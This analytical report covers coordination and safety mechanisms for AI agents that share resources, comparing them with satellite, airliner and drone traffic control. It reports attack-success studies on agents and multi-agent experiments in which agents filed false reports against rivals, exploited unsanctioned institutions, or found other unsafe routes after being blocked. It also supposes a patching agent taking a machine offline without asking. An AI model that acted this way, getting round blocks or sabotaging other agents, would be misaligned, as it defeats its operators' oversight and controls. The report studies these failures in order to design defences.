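Because Wang changed only this setting, the comparison is good evidence that acting on flags reduced successful attacks. But Wang counted every run that ended early as a failed attack, so with enforcement on, any attack that the review flagged readably was certain to count as failed. In effect, the experiment measured how often the review flagged plans that would otherwise have done harm.

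Wang also proposes a formula for the lowest possible rate of successful attacks:

attack success ≥ 1 − *p*_d × *p*_e

Here *p*_d is the chance that the review flags the harmful step, and *p*_e is the chance that the software then stops. Wang estimates *p*_d at 0.71. Without enforcement, *p*_e should be close to zero and nearly every attack should succeed, but fewer than half did. With enforcement, the formula gives a minimum success rate of 29%, but only 10.8% of attacks succeeded. The paper nevertheless presents both results as confirming the formula.

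A simpler explanation that fits the numbers better is that about half of the attacks fail for other reasons, such as the agent dropping the harmful step, and the review catches 71% of the rest. With enforcement, about 14% of attacks would then succeed (0.483 × 0.29), within the 95% confidence interval of 7% to 15% for the measured rate. The lack of enforcement would still account for most of the successful attacks, but the agent's own resistance would matter too.

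In the paper's title, Wang makes the broader claim that the same gap explains failures in Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI in which unsupervised agents committed crimes, starved or enforced conformity. Wang did not change anything in that simulation and describes the comparison as an analogy, so the experiments provide no direct evidence that a missing stop caused those failures.

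Wang attributes the remaining 10.8% to open-weight models whose flags never triggered a stop. But closed models had a similar problem in Wang's larger tests. Across 200 tasks, enforcement cut the attack success rate from 58.0% to 5.3% overall, but the rate was still 31.7% for Grok-4.3. On tasks from AgentDojo, an independent benchmark, Grok-4's rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%. Both models' reviews often lacked a verdict that the software could read. Whether the software can read the flag therefore matters more than whether the model is open or closed. A gate that only compares a server count with eight avoids this problem.

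A reviewer's verdict has to be correct as well as readable. Wang tested ten open-weight models as reviewers, and under one test condition they missed between 16% and 99% of the harmful steps. The largest model missed the most, so enforcing its verdicts would make almost no difference.

The near-zero rates for closed models may also depend on the software around the models. When Wang simulated two common agent frameworks, enforcement reduced the rate of successful attacks from 74% to 24% in AutoGen and from 83% to 31% in LangChain. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the paper is a preprint by a single author and gives the sample behind the 48.3% figure as 203 runs in one place and 723 in another.

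Blocking harmful actions does not ensure that an agent finishes its work safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating. But the same problem could plausibly arise on the ten servers. If the gate refuses an update, a patching agent still trying to finish might look for a way to take the machine offline without asking.

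### Sanctions among agents that share a resource

Most of the agents in these experiments worked alone. Experiments on shared resources put several agents together and give each a reason to take more than its share. An early example is GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024). As *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes it, five agents had to manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, without any outside authority. Weaker models exhausted the resource within a few rounds, and only the most capable models sustained it.

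Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between an institution that punished free-riders, who benefit from others' contributions without contributing, and one that did not. According to Yehia and colleagues, GPT-4o agents joined the institution with sanctions and cooperated. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, consistently chose the one without sanctions and exploited it. If this holds for newer models, optional sanctions would mostly bind the agents that need them least, so the rules for a shared environment would have to apply to every participant.

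Yehia and colleagues cite work by Faulkner and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4 agents in GovSim chose a leader and voted on policies. Groups with an elected leader did better and lasted longer than groups without one.

Letting agents punish each other has worked less well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used groups of four in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. After each round, players could pay to punish others. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who contributed most. Calling the punishment a fee or a deduction did not remove the problem, which the paper attributes to the cost of the sanctions. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not apply to the agents companies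 now use.

Agents that write their own rules may also leave out the sanctions. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), some agents agreed on rules by discussion, while an optimisation program developed rules for others. One of the program's rules was that each player should spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than ten. One group of agents instead set a minimum contribution that was supposed to apply automatically. Nothing in the simulation applied it, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply. It is easy to make the same mistake in a participation agreement by writing that a quota applies automatically without naming the system that will apply it.

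Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, compared ways of enforcing written rules in three competitive simulations of social media marketing, chatbot services and a fishery, the last adapted from GovSim. Groups had 4 to 64 agents, and each simulation ran for 15 rounds. In the main tests, half the agents were versions of a model that the researchers had either trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code or prompted to win at all costs.

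The trained agents often broke the rules, even though they were prompted to comply. The simplest form of enforcement, which removed any agent that another agent reported, did not solve this. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the trained agents filed so many false reports against competitors that honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones.

In the fishery, the same trained agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing by others reduced each agent's own catch, whereas in the other simulations an agent gained from removing any competitor. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports even in the fishery, so a shared interest in the resource does not always prevent false reports.

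Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best method removed good agents half as often as the simplest one, while removing bad agents at the same rate. An environment operator that depends on agents' reports should therefore record which agent made each report and whether it was true.

### Accidental clashes between different developers' agents

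There is much less evidence on mixed groups of agents. Cartagena and Teixeira, Munirathinam, and Okamoto and colleagues all compared models from several developers, but tested them one at a time. Ye and Steinhardt put many agents together, but mainly used one underlying model, as Anthropic did in its experiment with incompatible goals.

Wang combined models from different developers, with one reviewing another's plans. With enforcement on, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 33.3% of runs when a Claude model reviewed its plans and in none when it reviewed its own. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in no runs when GPT-5.5 reviewed its plans and in 14.8% when it reviewed its own. Wang argues that models from different developers share blind spots, but that would make an outside reviewer about as good as self-review. The results more likely reflect how good each reviewer was. The models were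 checking plans for harmful steps, not competing for the same servers.

Most of the evidence on blocking concerns attacks. A reviewer that looks for harmful steps would probably approve both actions that took the ten servers down to six, so its detection rate against attacks is a poor guide to how many accidental clashes it would catch. The method of stopping an agent should transfer better to accidental clashes, since a harness can end a run on any condition its software can detect.

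Munirathinam's tasks involved no attack, but each involved only one agent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* comes closer to accidental interference because its agents cause trouble by helping each other, though it tests standing instructions rather than warnings about a particular clash. These experiments do not show how often a timely warning would prevent an accidental clash between agents from different developers, or whether such agents would take more care if they knew somebody was watching.

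The company could find out by extending its staged trials on spare machines. It could run its three agents with no observer, with an observer they know about, with an observer that sends warnings, and with a gate. For each arrangement, it would record how often the count fell below eight and how many updates and removals the agents completed. If the count fell below eight in 20% of runs with no observer, the company would need about 200 runs per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that rate to 10%. Short tasks may cost little to test. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on more than 17,000 runs, but three agents working for hours would cost much more per run.

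## Warnings without command in air and space traffic

Satellite operators, airlines and drone companies have been sharing environments for much longer than AI agents have. Each operator steers its own vehicles, often on advice from someone who cannot steer them.

| System | Who sees | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Tracking services see most objects, and each operator knows its own plans | The tracking services, by sending collision warnings | Each operator, for its own satellites |
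| Airliners | Controllers by radar, and a device on each aircraft | The device, called TCAS | The controller assigns heights and routes, and the pilot flies the aircraft |
| Delivery drones | Competing service suppliers, by exchanging flight plans | The suppliers | The suppliers before take-off and the drones in flight, under the regulator's rules |

### A missed message in orbit

The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns operators when two of them may pass too close. It has no power to order a foreign agency or a private company to move a satellite. Each operator works out the probability of a collision, compares it with its own threshold and decides what to do.

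In August 2019, US data suggested that Aeolus, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite that measured wind, might collide with SpaceX's internet satellite Starlink 44 at 11:02 UTC on Monday 2 September. According to ESA (2019), the agency contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to act. On Thursday evening, the probability of a collision passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for moving a satellite. ESA prepared to raise Aeolus by 350 metres and kept monitoring. By Sunday the probability was about 1 in 1,000, so ESA sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters between 10:14 and 10:18 on Monday, half an orbit before the predicted encounter. About half an hour after the predicted encounter, it made radio contact as expected.

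SpaceX later explained its silence in a statement quoted by Futurism. It had last spoken to the Aeolus team on 28 August, when the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000 and, by its account, both sides thought a manoeuvre unnecessary. Later US updates put the probability at about 1 in 590. They came days early, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept the operator on duty, the only person at the company who could act on them, from seeing them.

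ESA could move safely because it expected Starlink 44 to stay on its course. According to International Business Times, Holger Krag, then ESA's head of space safety, told Forbes, "It was at least clear who had to react." But SpaceX had answered when the risk was far lower. If the Starlink operator had seen the later messages and moved without telling ESA, the two manoeuvres might have cancelled each other out. By luck, the bug kept the operator from seeing those messages, and Starlink 44 stayed where ESA expected it to be.

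### Who moves when both satellites can dodge

ESA and SpaceX settled the matter by email, a method Krag called archaic even then. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. Its satellites now move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with the usual industry threshold of 1 in 10,000.

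The low threshold partly determines which satellite moves. A Starlink satellite will usually move long before the other operator thinks it necessary, and the other operator then sees the risk fall and does nothing. SpaceX says that, outside special agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid its own fewer than 20 times in the six months. This works less well between two equally cautious constellations, because both satellites might make the same manoeuvre, such as climbing 350 metres, and stay on course to meet.

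NASA's Starling mission, four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, flew at the same altitude as SpaceX's Starlink. In a NASA paper for a 2024 conference on small satellites, Newman warned that the two constellations would risk a collision unless somebody screened their planned manoeuvres beforehand. NASA and SpaceX built a service that receives planned trajectories from both sides and quickly reports any close approach. One operator then accepts responsibility for moving. In the test that NASA describes, Starling took responsibility and then planned its manoeuvre autonomously.

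SpaceX also divides responsibility by time when another operator's satellite passes through its orbits. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision until shortly before the encounter, when SpaceX takes over. SpaceX still has time to move if the other operator does nothing or too little. The two operators also don't need to talk about each encounter.

These arrangements depend on knowing where the other satellite is going. According to *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, SpaceX says that Starlink satellites came near about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and that only about half of these shared orbital data. SpaceX also counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that occurred within four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre by the other satellite, though not all were dangerous. Starlink describes a case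 from late 2025 in which a satellite whose operator shared no trajectory was due to pass at a safe 9,000 metres. Five hours before the encounter it manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 metres.

SpaceX has a commercial interest here, since it wants the regulator to impose the same reporting duties on its competitors, but its complaints are specific. Some operators list no contact details, and others upload trajectories that are too late or physically impossible. When SpaceX can't reach an operator, it moves its own satellite. It has also begun tracking other satellites with the navigation cameras on its own. Starlink's documentation, *Stargaze*, still calls the operators' own trajectories the most definitive source.

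The United States is building a civilian warning service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), to take over this work from the military. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space*, 87 organisations with more than 11,380 satellites were using it in October 2026. One of them, SpaceX, has about 9,800 satellites, judging by its manoeuvre rates. If it has enrolled them all, the other 86 organisations have only about 1,600 between them.

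TraCSS observes space traffic but has no authority over it, and it is still a trial. Jewett (2026), in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*, reported in August that doubts about funding were holding it back. The military service continues alongside it. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* says that governments have read-only access to data about satellites connected with their country. It also says that the service comes without any warranty and that nobody can sue the US government over the data.

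More traffic will make small errors matter more. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, the debris researcher Hugh Lewis projects that Starlink may make over a million avoidance manoeuvres a year by 2030. If each manoeuvre left an independent one-in-a-million chance of collision, a million manoeuvres would carry a 63% chance of at least one collision.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

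Aircraft have seconds to avoid each other, compared with days for satellites. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates when each will be closest. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

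The two aircraft's systems coordinate these advisories by radio. When one system selects a climb, it signals the other not to climb, so the other selects a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the system on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. This keeps the aircraft from dodging into each other, provided that both crews obey, since TCAS in its usual form cannot move the controls.

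On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow and a Boeing cargo jet from Bergamo were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, known as the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
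|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to the other aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports by radio that it is descending on TCAS advice |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS had issued an instruction to climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

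Both crews were following instructions. According to the BFU, the Tupolev crew's operations manual called following air traffic control the most important way to avoid a collision and TCAS an additional aid, though another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The investigators found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict, when one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

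The controller did not know that he was contradicting TCAS, because his screen did not show its advisories and he did not register the Boeing's report. He was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict alarm. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar about two minutes before the collision, which left enough time for a warning. They had no authority over either aircraft and repeatedly tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through because the main telephone system was also down for maintenance.

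In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made this explicit in its procedures in late 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

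The rule gives precedence to the source that coordinates both aircraft. The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he had given the Boeing no instruction and did not know that TCAS had given it one. TCAS version 7.1 later added a safeguard for crews that still do the opposite of their advisories. It can detect that one aircraft is not following its advisory and reverse the advisories to both, so that the complying crew moves out of the way.

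### Drone companies that exchange flight plans

Delivery drones fly low, and there are too many for controllers to direct one by one. In the United States, companies called service suppliers check flight plans for conflicts before take-off. ASTM F3548, a standard published by ASTM International, lets competing suppliers do this together.

Each supplier describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each reserved for a period of time. A shared directory records which suppliers have flights in an area but does not hold the full plans. A supplier planning a flight looks up in the directory which suppliers to contact, gets the details from them and adjusts its own plan to avoid overlaps. It then submits the plan to the directory with the version numbers of the plans it checked. If another supplier has since added or changed a relevant plan, a version number is missing or out of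 date, and the directory rejects the submission.

This check prevents the kind of fault that reduced the ten servers to six. The directory ensures only that a supplier has seen the other plans, and the supplier judges whether they conflict. Between flights of equal priority, the first to register normally keeps its airspace. An emergency flight may take priority, and the operators it displaces have to plan again.

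The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, does not run this exchange, but under its 2020 concept for drone traffic it keeps authority over the airspace, approves the suppliers, decides which flights have priority and can close areas. In July 2024 it allowed Wing and Zipline, two competing delivery companies, to use this kind of coordination to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without people on the ground watching the drones. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, Parts 108 and 146 of its regulations, that would certify the suppliers and require flights beyond the operator's sight to use their conflict checks.

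Planning cannot remove every conflict, because drones run late and drift off course. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) examines how drones might detect the rest in flight. Each drone projects both paths forward and raises an alarm if the other drone would enter a protected zone around it within a set look-ahead time. If two drones are 1,000 metres apart and closing at 40 metres a second, and the zone has a radius of 100 metres, the intrusion is 22.5 seconds away. With a look-ahead time of 22.5 seconds, the chance of detection is below 50%, because small errors in position and speed can make the intrusion seem later than it is or hide it. The chance changes as the drones approach and check again, so a longer look-ahead time gives them more opportunities to detect the intrusion.

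Rahman and colleagues also compared two ways for drones to avoid each other. The first makes the smallest change of speed or direction that keeps one drone out of the other's zone. The second pushes the drones apart to increase the distance between them at their closest point. The second prevented more intrusions, especially between drones with similar speeds and directions, where the first was sensitive to measurement errors.

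### Two fleets with separately trained policies

Competing companies may train their own software for avoiding other aircraft, and they have reasons to keep it secret. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two companies with ten drones each, delivering packages over a suburb of Dallas. The drones flew four fixed routes of about 10 kilometres that merged at two points and crossed at one. Every three seconds, each drone could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It had the position and speed of nearby drones but no information about how the other company's software made decisions.

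In some versions, each company trained its own policy by reinforcement learning, which improves software by trial and error. In others, one or both companies used fixed rules written by people. The researchers also varied the hardware. The weaker drones flew at up to 30 metres a second and sensed others within 750 metres, while the stronger ones flew at up to 45 metres a second and sensed others within 1,000 metres. A near-collision was any approach closer than 100 metres.

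| Company A | Company B | Near-collisions per run | Average flight, A and B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drones, fixed rules | Weak drones, fixed rules | 0.77 | 5.9 and 7.1 |
| Strong drones, learned | Weak drones, learned | 0.22 | 7.2 and 8.9 |
| Strong drones, learned | Weak drones, fixed rules | 0.006 | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Strong drones, fixed rules | Strong drones, fixed rules | 0.53 | 5.1 and 5.1 |
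| Strong drones, learned | Strong drones, learned | 0.30 | 7.4 and 7.5 |
| Strong drones, learned | Strong drones, fixed rules | 0.14 | 5.5 and 5.0 |

Two learned policies had fewer near-collisions than two sets of fixed rules, even though neither company saw the other's software. With unequal drones, they still had about one near-collision in every four or five runs, which would be far too many for a real city. They also flew more slowly. Sharifi and colleagues call the pairing of two learned policies more efficient than a mixed pairing because it scored better on the training reward, but its flights took longer in both comparisons.

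The mixed pairing was the safest with either hardware. The figure of 0.006 is based on only a few events, so its exact size is uncertain. One likely explanation is that a learning policy can adapt more easily to a neighbour whose behaviour stays fixed than to one that is also changing. ESA had the same advantage when it could assume that Starlink 44 would not move.

Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that the outcome discriminates against the company with weaker drones, whose flights took about 24% longer when both policies were learned. This is a doubtful measure of fairness, since the weaker drones would need 49% longer for the same route even at top speed with no traffic. The comparison with identical drones is more informative. In that case, the company with the learned policy took about 9% longer than the one with fixed rules, which suggests that it gave way more often.

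The two companies trained separate policies, but in the same simulation and against each other, over 2,500 runs. Agents from different developers usually first interact in a live environment. The results therefore support letting such agents practise together on spare machines, but provide little evidence of how they would behave without that practice.

### What software agents can borrow

The ten servers need a rule like the one adopted after Überlingen for which instruction takes precedence. Suppose the scheduler tells the patching agent to go ahead with an update, and an observer then tells it to put the server back. GPT-4o and Claude Code already differed over whether to trust their prompt or a server's notice, so two agents that receive the same pair of messages may do opposite things. The company should decide in advance which source the agents should follow and write the same rule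 into every agent's instructions. The aviation rule suggests favouring a source that reads the current count and directs all three agents over one that messages a single agent.

Contacts also need testing. Nobody noticed the failures in SpaceX's paging system and Zurich's telephones until somebody needed those systems. On the rented servers, the company could send the hosting firm a test alarm every week and record how long a person takes to answer. It also needs a safe action to take when nobody answers. For example, SpaceX moves its own satellite, and the company can stop its own cost agent from removing servers.

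A warning has to leave enough time for whoever must respond. ESA had five days from first contacting SpaceX, enough for people to exchange emails, while the Überlingen crews had 36 seconds from the first TCAS advisory. An agent may take a server offline within a second of deciding to, so the patching agent has to announce its updates in advance. Dividing responsibility by time would also suit the servers. The patching agent could be responsible for avoiding a clash until ten minutes before an update, and the hosting firm's gate after that.

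Other features of air and space traffic are harder to reproduce among AI agents. SpaceX can count the manoeuvring satellites that come near its own, and most of them have an identifiable operator. Pilots and controllers train for years and can lose their licences, whereas an agent on the public internet may have no known owner. A collision also harms both sides, but a software agent may lose nothing by interfering with another.

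Physics also makes monitoring easier, because an outsider can track a satellite and predict where it will be tomorrow, or notice within hours that it has changed course. Observers can't predict a software agent's next action from its last one in the same way, so they depend far more on what the agent declares. However, a gate can make a software agent wait, which nobody can do with an aircraft in flight.

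## Preventing clashes before agents act

Because a software agent can wait, the company can check whether an action is safe before the agent takes it. The company can ask agents to declare their plans, have them reserve the resources they need, give each a fixed quota, or put a gate in front of the servers. The table lists these mechanisms from least to most binding.

| Mechanism | What an agent has to do | If the agent ignores it | On the ten servers |
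|---|---|---|---|
| Declared intention | Announce what it plans to change | The action still takes effect | The patching agent announces an update of two servers at 02:00 |
| Reservation | Claim what it needs, and wait if another agent has it | The action takes effect unless something checks the claims | The patching agent claims the right to have two servers out |
| Quota | Stay within a fixed share | The action takes effect unless something counts each agent's use | Each agent may have one server out |
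| Gate | Submit each action and wait for the result | The action has no effect, unless the agent finds another route | A check refuses any removal that would leave fewer than eight servers |

### Announcing plans through MPAC

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, a set of 21 message types for agents that act for different people or organisations. Agents send the messages to a coordinator, a program that puts every change in a single order. The protocol would suit the rented servers, where the cost agent belongs to the company and the patching agent to the hosting firm. An update would go through these steps:

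1. Each agent joins with a HELLO message that lists the roles it wants. The coordinator replies with SESSION_INFO, which states the rules and the roles it has granted. Regular HEARTBEAT messages then show that the agent is still running.
2. The patching agent sends INTENT_ANNOUNCE. This message states its objective, its scope (the resources it will touch), a priority and a time limit. It can also state what information the plan relies on.
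3. The coordinator compares the scope with those of other announced plans. If the cost agent's plan overlaps, the coordinator sends both agents a CONFLICT_REPORT, a record with its own identifier, a category, a severity and the names of those involved.
4. Each agent answers with CONFLICT_ACK, marking the report as seen, accepted or disputed.
5. Once the conflict is settled, the patching agent sends OP_PROPOSE to request permission, and the coordinator grants or refuses it.
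6. After making the change, the agent sends OP_COMMIT with a fingerprint of the affected resources before and after. If the "before" fingerprint is out of date, the coordinator rejects the commit, and the agent has to read the new state and try again.

A commit also carries its causal context as a counter called a Lamport timestamp. Each party raises its counter with every event, and raises it above any number it receives, so an event always has a lower number than any event it influenced. If the cost agent's removal is numbered 41 and the patching agent's commit is numbered 38, an auditor knows that the patching agent did not base its commit on news of the removal. If the commit were numbered 45, the auditor could not tell from the numbers whether it did, because the counter may have risen for other reasons. A second number, the epoch, goes up whenever the coordinator restarts after a failure,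 so that nobody can mistake an old message for a new one.

People can override the agents. MPAC requires a route to a human for conflicts that the participants designate, and an agent can send CONFLICT_ESCALATE to pass a dispute to a named arbiter. The coordinator accepts a RESOLUTION only from someone with authority to decide at that stage. If no decision arrives in time, the coordinator freezes the contested resources and rejects further commits that affect them.

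The steps above describe MPAC's pre-commit mode. In its post-commit mode, an agent makes a change before reporting it, so a rejected commit may leave damage to repair. The servers therefore need the pre-commit mode. Even in that mode, the agent makes the change itself, so the coordinator's decision is binding only if the servers reject changes it has not authorised.

The company also has to choose the scope carefully. In the night-time clash, the agents acted on different servers, so their scopes would not have overlapped and their fingerprints would still have matched. To expose the conflict, the company has to list the spare capacity as a separate resource. In a demonstration where three agents planned a family holiday, Qian and colleagues similarly treated each budget category as a shared resource.

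### How MPAC performed

Qian and colleagues ran seven demonstrations, most of them with Claude models making the agents' decisions. In one, an agent repairing a security fault and an agent removing duplicated code announced plans that overlapped on two files. Asked separately, both said the security repair should go first. The first commit from the agent removing duplicated code then failed because it was based on the old versions of the files, so the agent redid its work on the new versions.

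The only performance comparison used three agents to review a code change that affected three modules. The agents took 131.76 seconds when they worked one after another and 27.38 seconds when they worked in parallel with MPAC. Time lost to waiting and rework fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, while the agents' total thinking time fell only slightly, from 63.11 to 57.13 seconds.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from MPAC. Three agents that divided 63 seconds of thinking equally and worked in parallel would finish in about 21 seconds without any protocol. They might clash, but the comparison included no uncoordinated parallel run to show how often. Each arrangement ran once, and the published results cover time but not the quality of the reviews.

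There is better evidence that different developers could implement the protocol. Qian and colleagues wrote separate versions in Python and TypeScript, which exchanged 14 messages without a mismatch. They also ran 66 tests in which a participant tried to get around the rules, for example by appointing itself arbiter. But MPAC is still a draft. It depends on a single coordinator that every participant has to trust, and it finds overlaps only by comparing the lists that agents declare.

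### Reserving the two spare servers

The company has ten servers and needs at least eight working, so no more than two can be out at once. It can create two slots and require an agent to reserve one for each server it takes out. Under this rule, on the night of the clash, the cost agent would reserve both slots and remove two idle servers. The patching agent would find no slot free and wait, so eight servers would keep working.

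Reservations need a time limit because an agent may crash while holding one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents claim tasks in a shared file protected by a lock, a reservation that only one agent can hold at a time. Some agents held the lock too long, did not release it or failed while holding it.

But a reservation with a time limit can expire before the agent finishes, allowing the clash it was meant to prevent. On another night, the patching agent reserves both places for 15 minutes, but its update takes 20.

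| Time | Event | Places reserved | Servers working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The patching agent reserves both places and takes two servers out | 2 | 8 |
| 02:15 | The reservation expires | 0 | 8 |
| 02:16 | The cost agent reserves both places and removes two other servers | 2 | 6 |
| 02:20 | The patching agent returns its two servers | 2 | 8 |

For four minutes, only six servers are working, although each agent had a valid reservation when it acted. A one-hour limit would have prevented this, but a crashed agent could then block the other agents for up to an hour.

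A better remedy is to free a place only when the server is back. The patching agent renews its reservation every five minutes while it works. If the renewals stop, the coordinator marks the reservation as suspended and checks the servers before giving the places to another agent. A gate should also count the working servers whenever an agent tries to remove one. At 02:16 it would count eight and refuse the cost agent, regardless of the reservations.

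MPAC provides part of this remedy. When an agent's heartbeats stop, the coordinator suspends its plans, and another agent may take them over with approval. But a plan also expires when its time limit runs out, so the 02:16 mistake could recur in an MPAC session if the patching agent underestimated how long its update would take and did not extend the limit.

An agent can also freeze, lose its reservation and then resume its work. To prevent this from causing a clash, the coordinator can number the reservations, and the system that carries out the changes can reject any request with a lower number than the latest it has received. Engineers call this number a fencing token. Fencing tokens are most useful for resources that a gate cannot simply count, such as a settings file. They block only new actions, so they wouldn't bring back a server that was already offline.

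### Giving each agent a quota

Reservations can also be unfair. A removed server stays out until the reliability agent needs it again, so the cost agent could hold both reservations for days while updates wait. The company could instead let each agent have one server out at a time. As long as these quotas add up to no more than two, the agents keep the minimum number of servers running without exchanging messages.

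Under separate quotas, one agent cannot use the other's spare place. If an update takes 20 minutes, updating ten servers one at a time takes 200 minutes, even on nights when the cost agent has nothing to remove. Updating them in pairs would take 100 minutes. Hardware failures do not count against either quota, so a breakdown while both agents are using their places would leave seven servers working. A gate that counts the working servers could at least block further removals after a breakdown.

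Quotas are also useful for limiting requests, which overwhelmed the system in Anthropic's queue experiment.

### Submitting proposals to a gate

In He and Yu's OpenKedge protocol, agents submit a proposal describing the result they want, because they cannot change the system directly. The software gathers current information about the system, tests the proposal against written rules, and approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person.

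To find conflicts, OpenKedge translates each proposal *i* into a set *F*ᵢ of facts that would be true afterwards. The relation

Conflict(*F*ᵢ, *F*ⱼ)

is true if, and only if, the two sets contain requirements that exclude each other, or would cause incompatible changes to resources that both affect. "The shop is open" conflicts with "the shop is closed". Proposals about separate resources do not conflict, so the system can approve both. If there is a conflict, OpenKedge compares the agents' authority and record of reliability to decide which proposal wins.

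Comparing proposals two at a time is not enough to keep at least eight of the ten servers running. If three proposals would each remove one server, any two are compatible, but all three would leave seven. The company therefore has to include the minimum of eight in the rules for testing each proposal. The count also has to include removals that the gate has approved but that have not happened yet, or the gate could approve too many at once.

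An approved proposal becomes an execution contract *C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*), where *a* is the permitted action, *R* the resources it may affect and *T* the time allowed. For example, a contract for an update could allow an agent to take server 3 out of service until 02:20. The agent receives temporary credentials that work only within these bounds. If it tries to update server 5 by mistake, the attempt fails.

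He and Yu tested OpenKedge in simulations. When a person proposed that a business was open and an agent proposed that it was closed, the system rejected the agent's proposal. It also blocked an agent from deleting a machine that looked unused but that other services needed. In the test closest to the server example, an agent proposed cutting a cluster's capacity during heavy traffic, and OpenKedge blocked that too.

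In a test with 10,000 proposals submitted concurrently, repeated runs always produced the same decisions. The system handled up to 3,200 changes a second. Checking the rules took 11 milliseconds on average, which hardly matters for an agent that takes several seconds to choose each action.

The blocked actions are weaker evidence because He and Yu chose hazards that their rules could recognise, and they report no error rate for unforeseen hazards. They acknowledge that people have to write the rules and anticipate the dangers. The precise check in Zheng and colleagues' database tests had the same weakness.

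### Locking first or checking at commit

The rented-server examples assume that agents can decide quickly, but an agent writing code may read a file, reason for ten minutes and then change it. It can lock the file at the start so that nobody else changes it in the meantime, or it can work without a lock and check, when it commits its edit, whether anything it relied on has changed.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why neither method suits language-model agents as well as it suits databases. A database transaction usually finishes in a fraction of a second, so a lock delays others little and a failed transaction takes little work to repeat. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while it reasons, or discard minutes of paid computation when its check fails. Which is worse depends on how often agents try to use the same resources.

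Suppose two agents start together on tasks that take ten minutes each. If both need the same lock, they finish after 20 minutes. If they work without the lock and check for conflicts at commit, they finish after ten minutes when there is no conflict. When there is one, an agent has to start again, so they finish after 20 minutes and the company also pays for the discarded work. The average is 11 minutes if the chance of a conflict is 10%, but 19.5 minutes if it is 95%.

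Cursor found that locks slowed twenty agents to the output of two or three, because the agents spent most of their time waiting. The company then tried checking for clashes at commit instead.

*CoAgent* compares the methods on ten pairs of office and cloud-repair tasks, each designed to produce a conflict, with ten trials for each pair and method. In one pair, the first agent has to repair three services that a faulty update left running the wrong version of their software. The second agent creates a canary, a trial copy of one service that will later receive a small share of real traffic. Without coordination, the second agent copies the faulty version before the repair. The first agent has already listed the services to fix, so it misses the new copy, and both agents report success.

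| Method | Average speed across all ten pairs | Time for the canary pair | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
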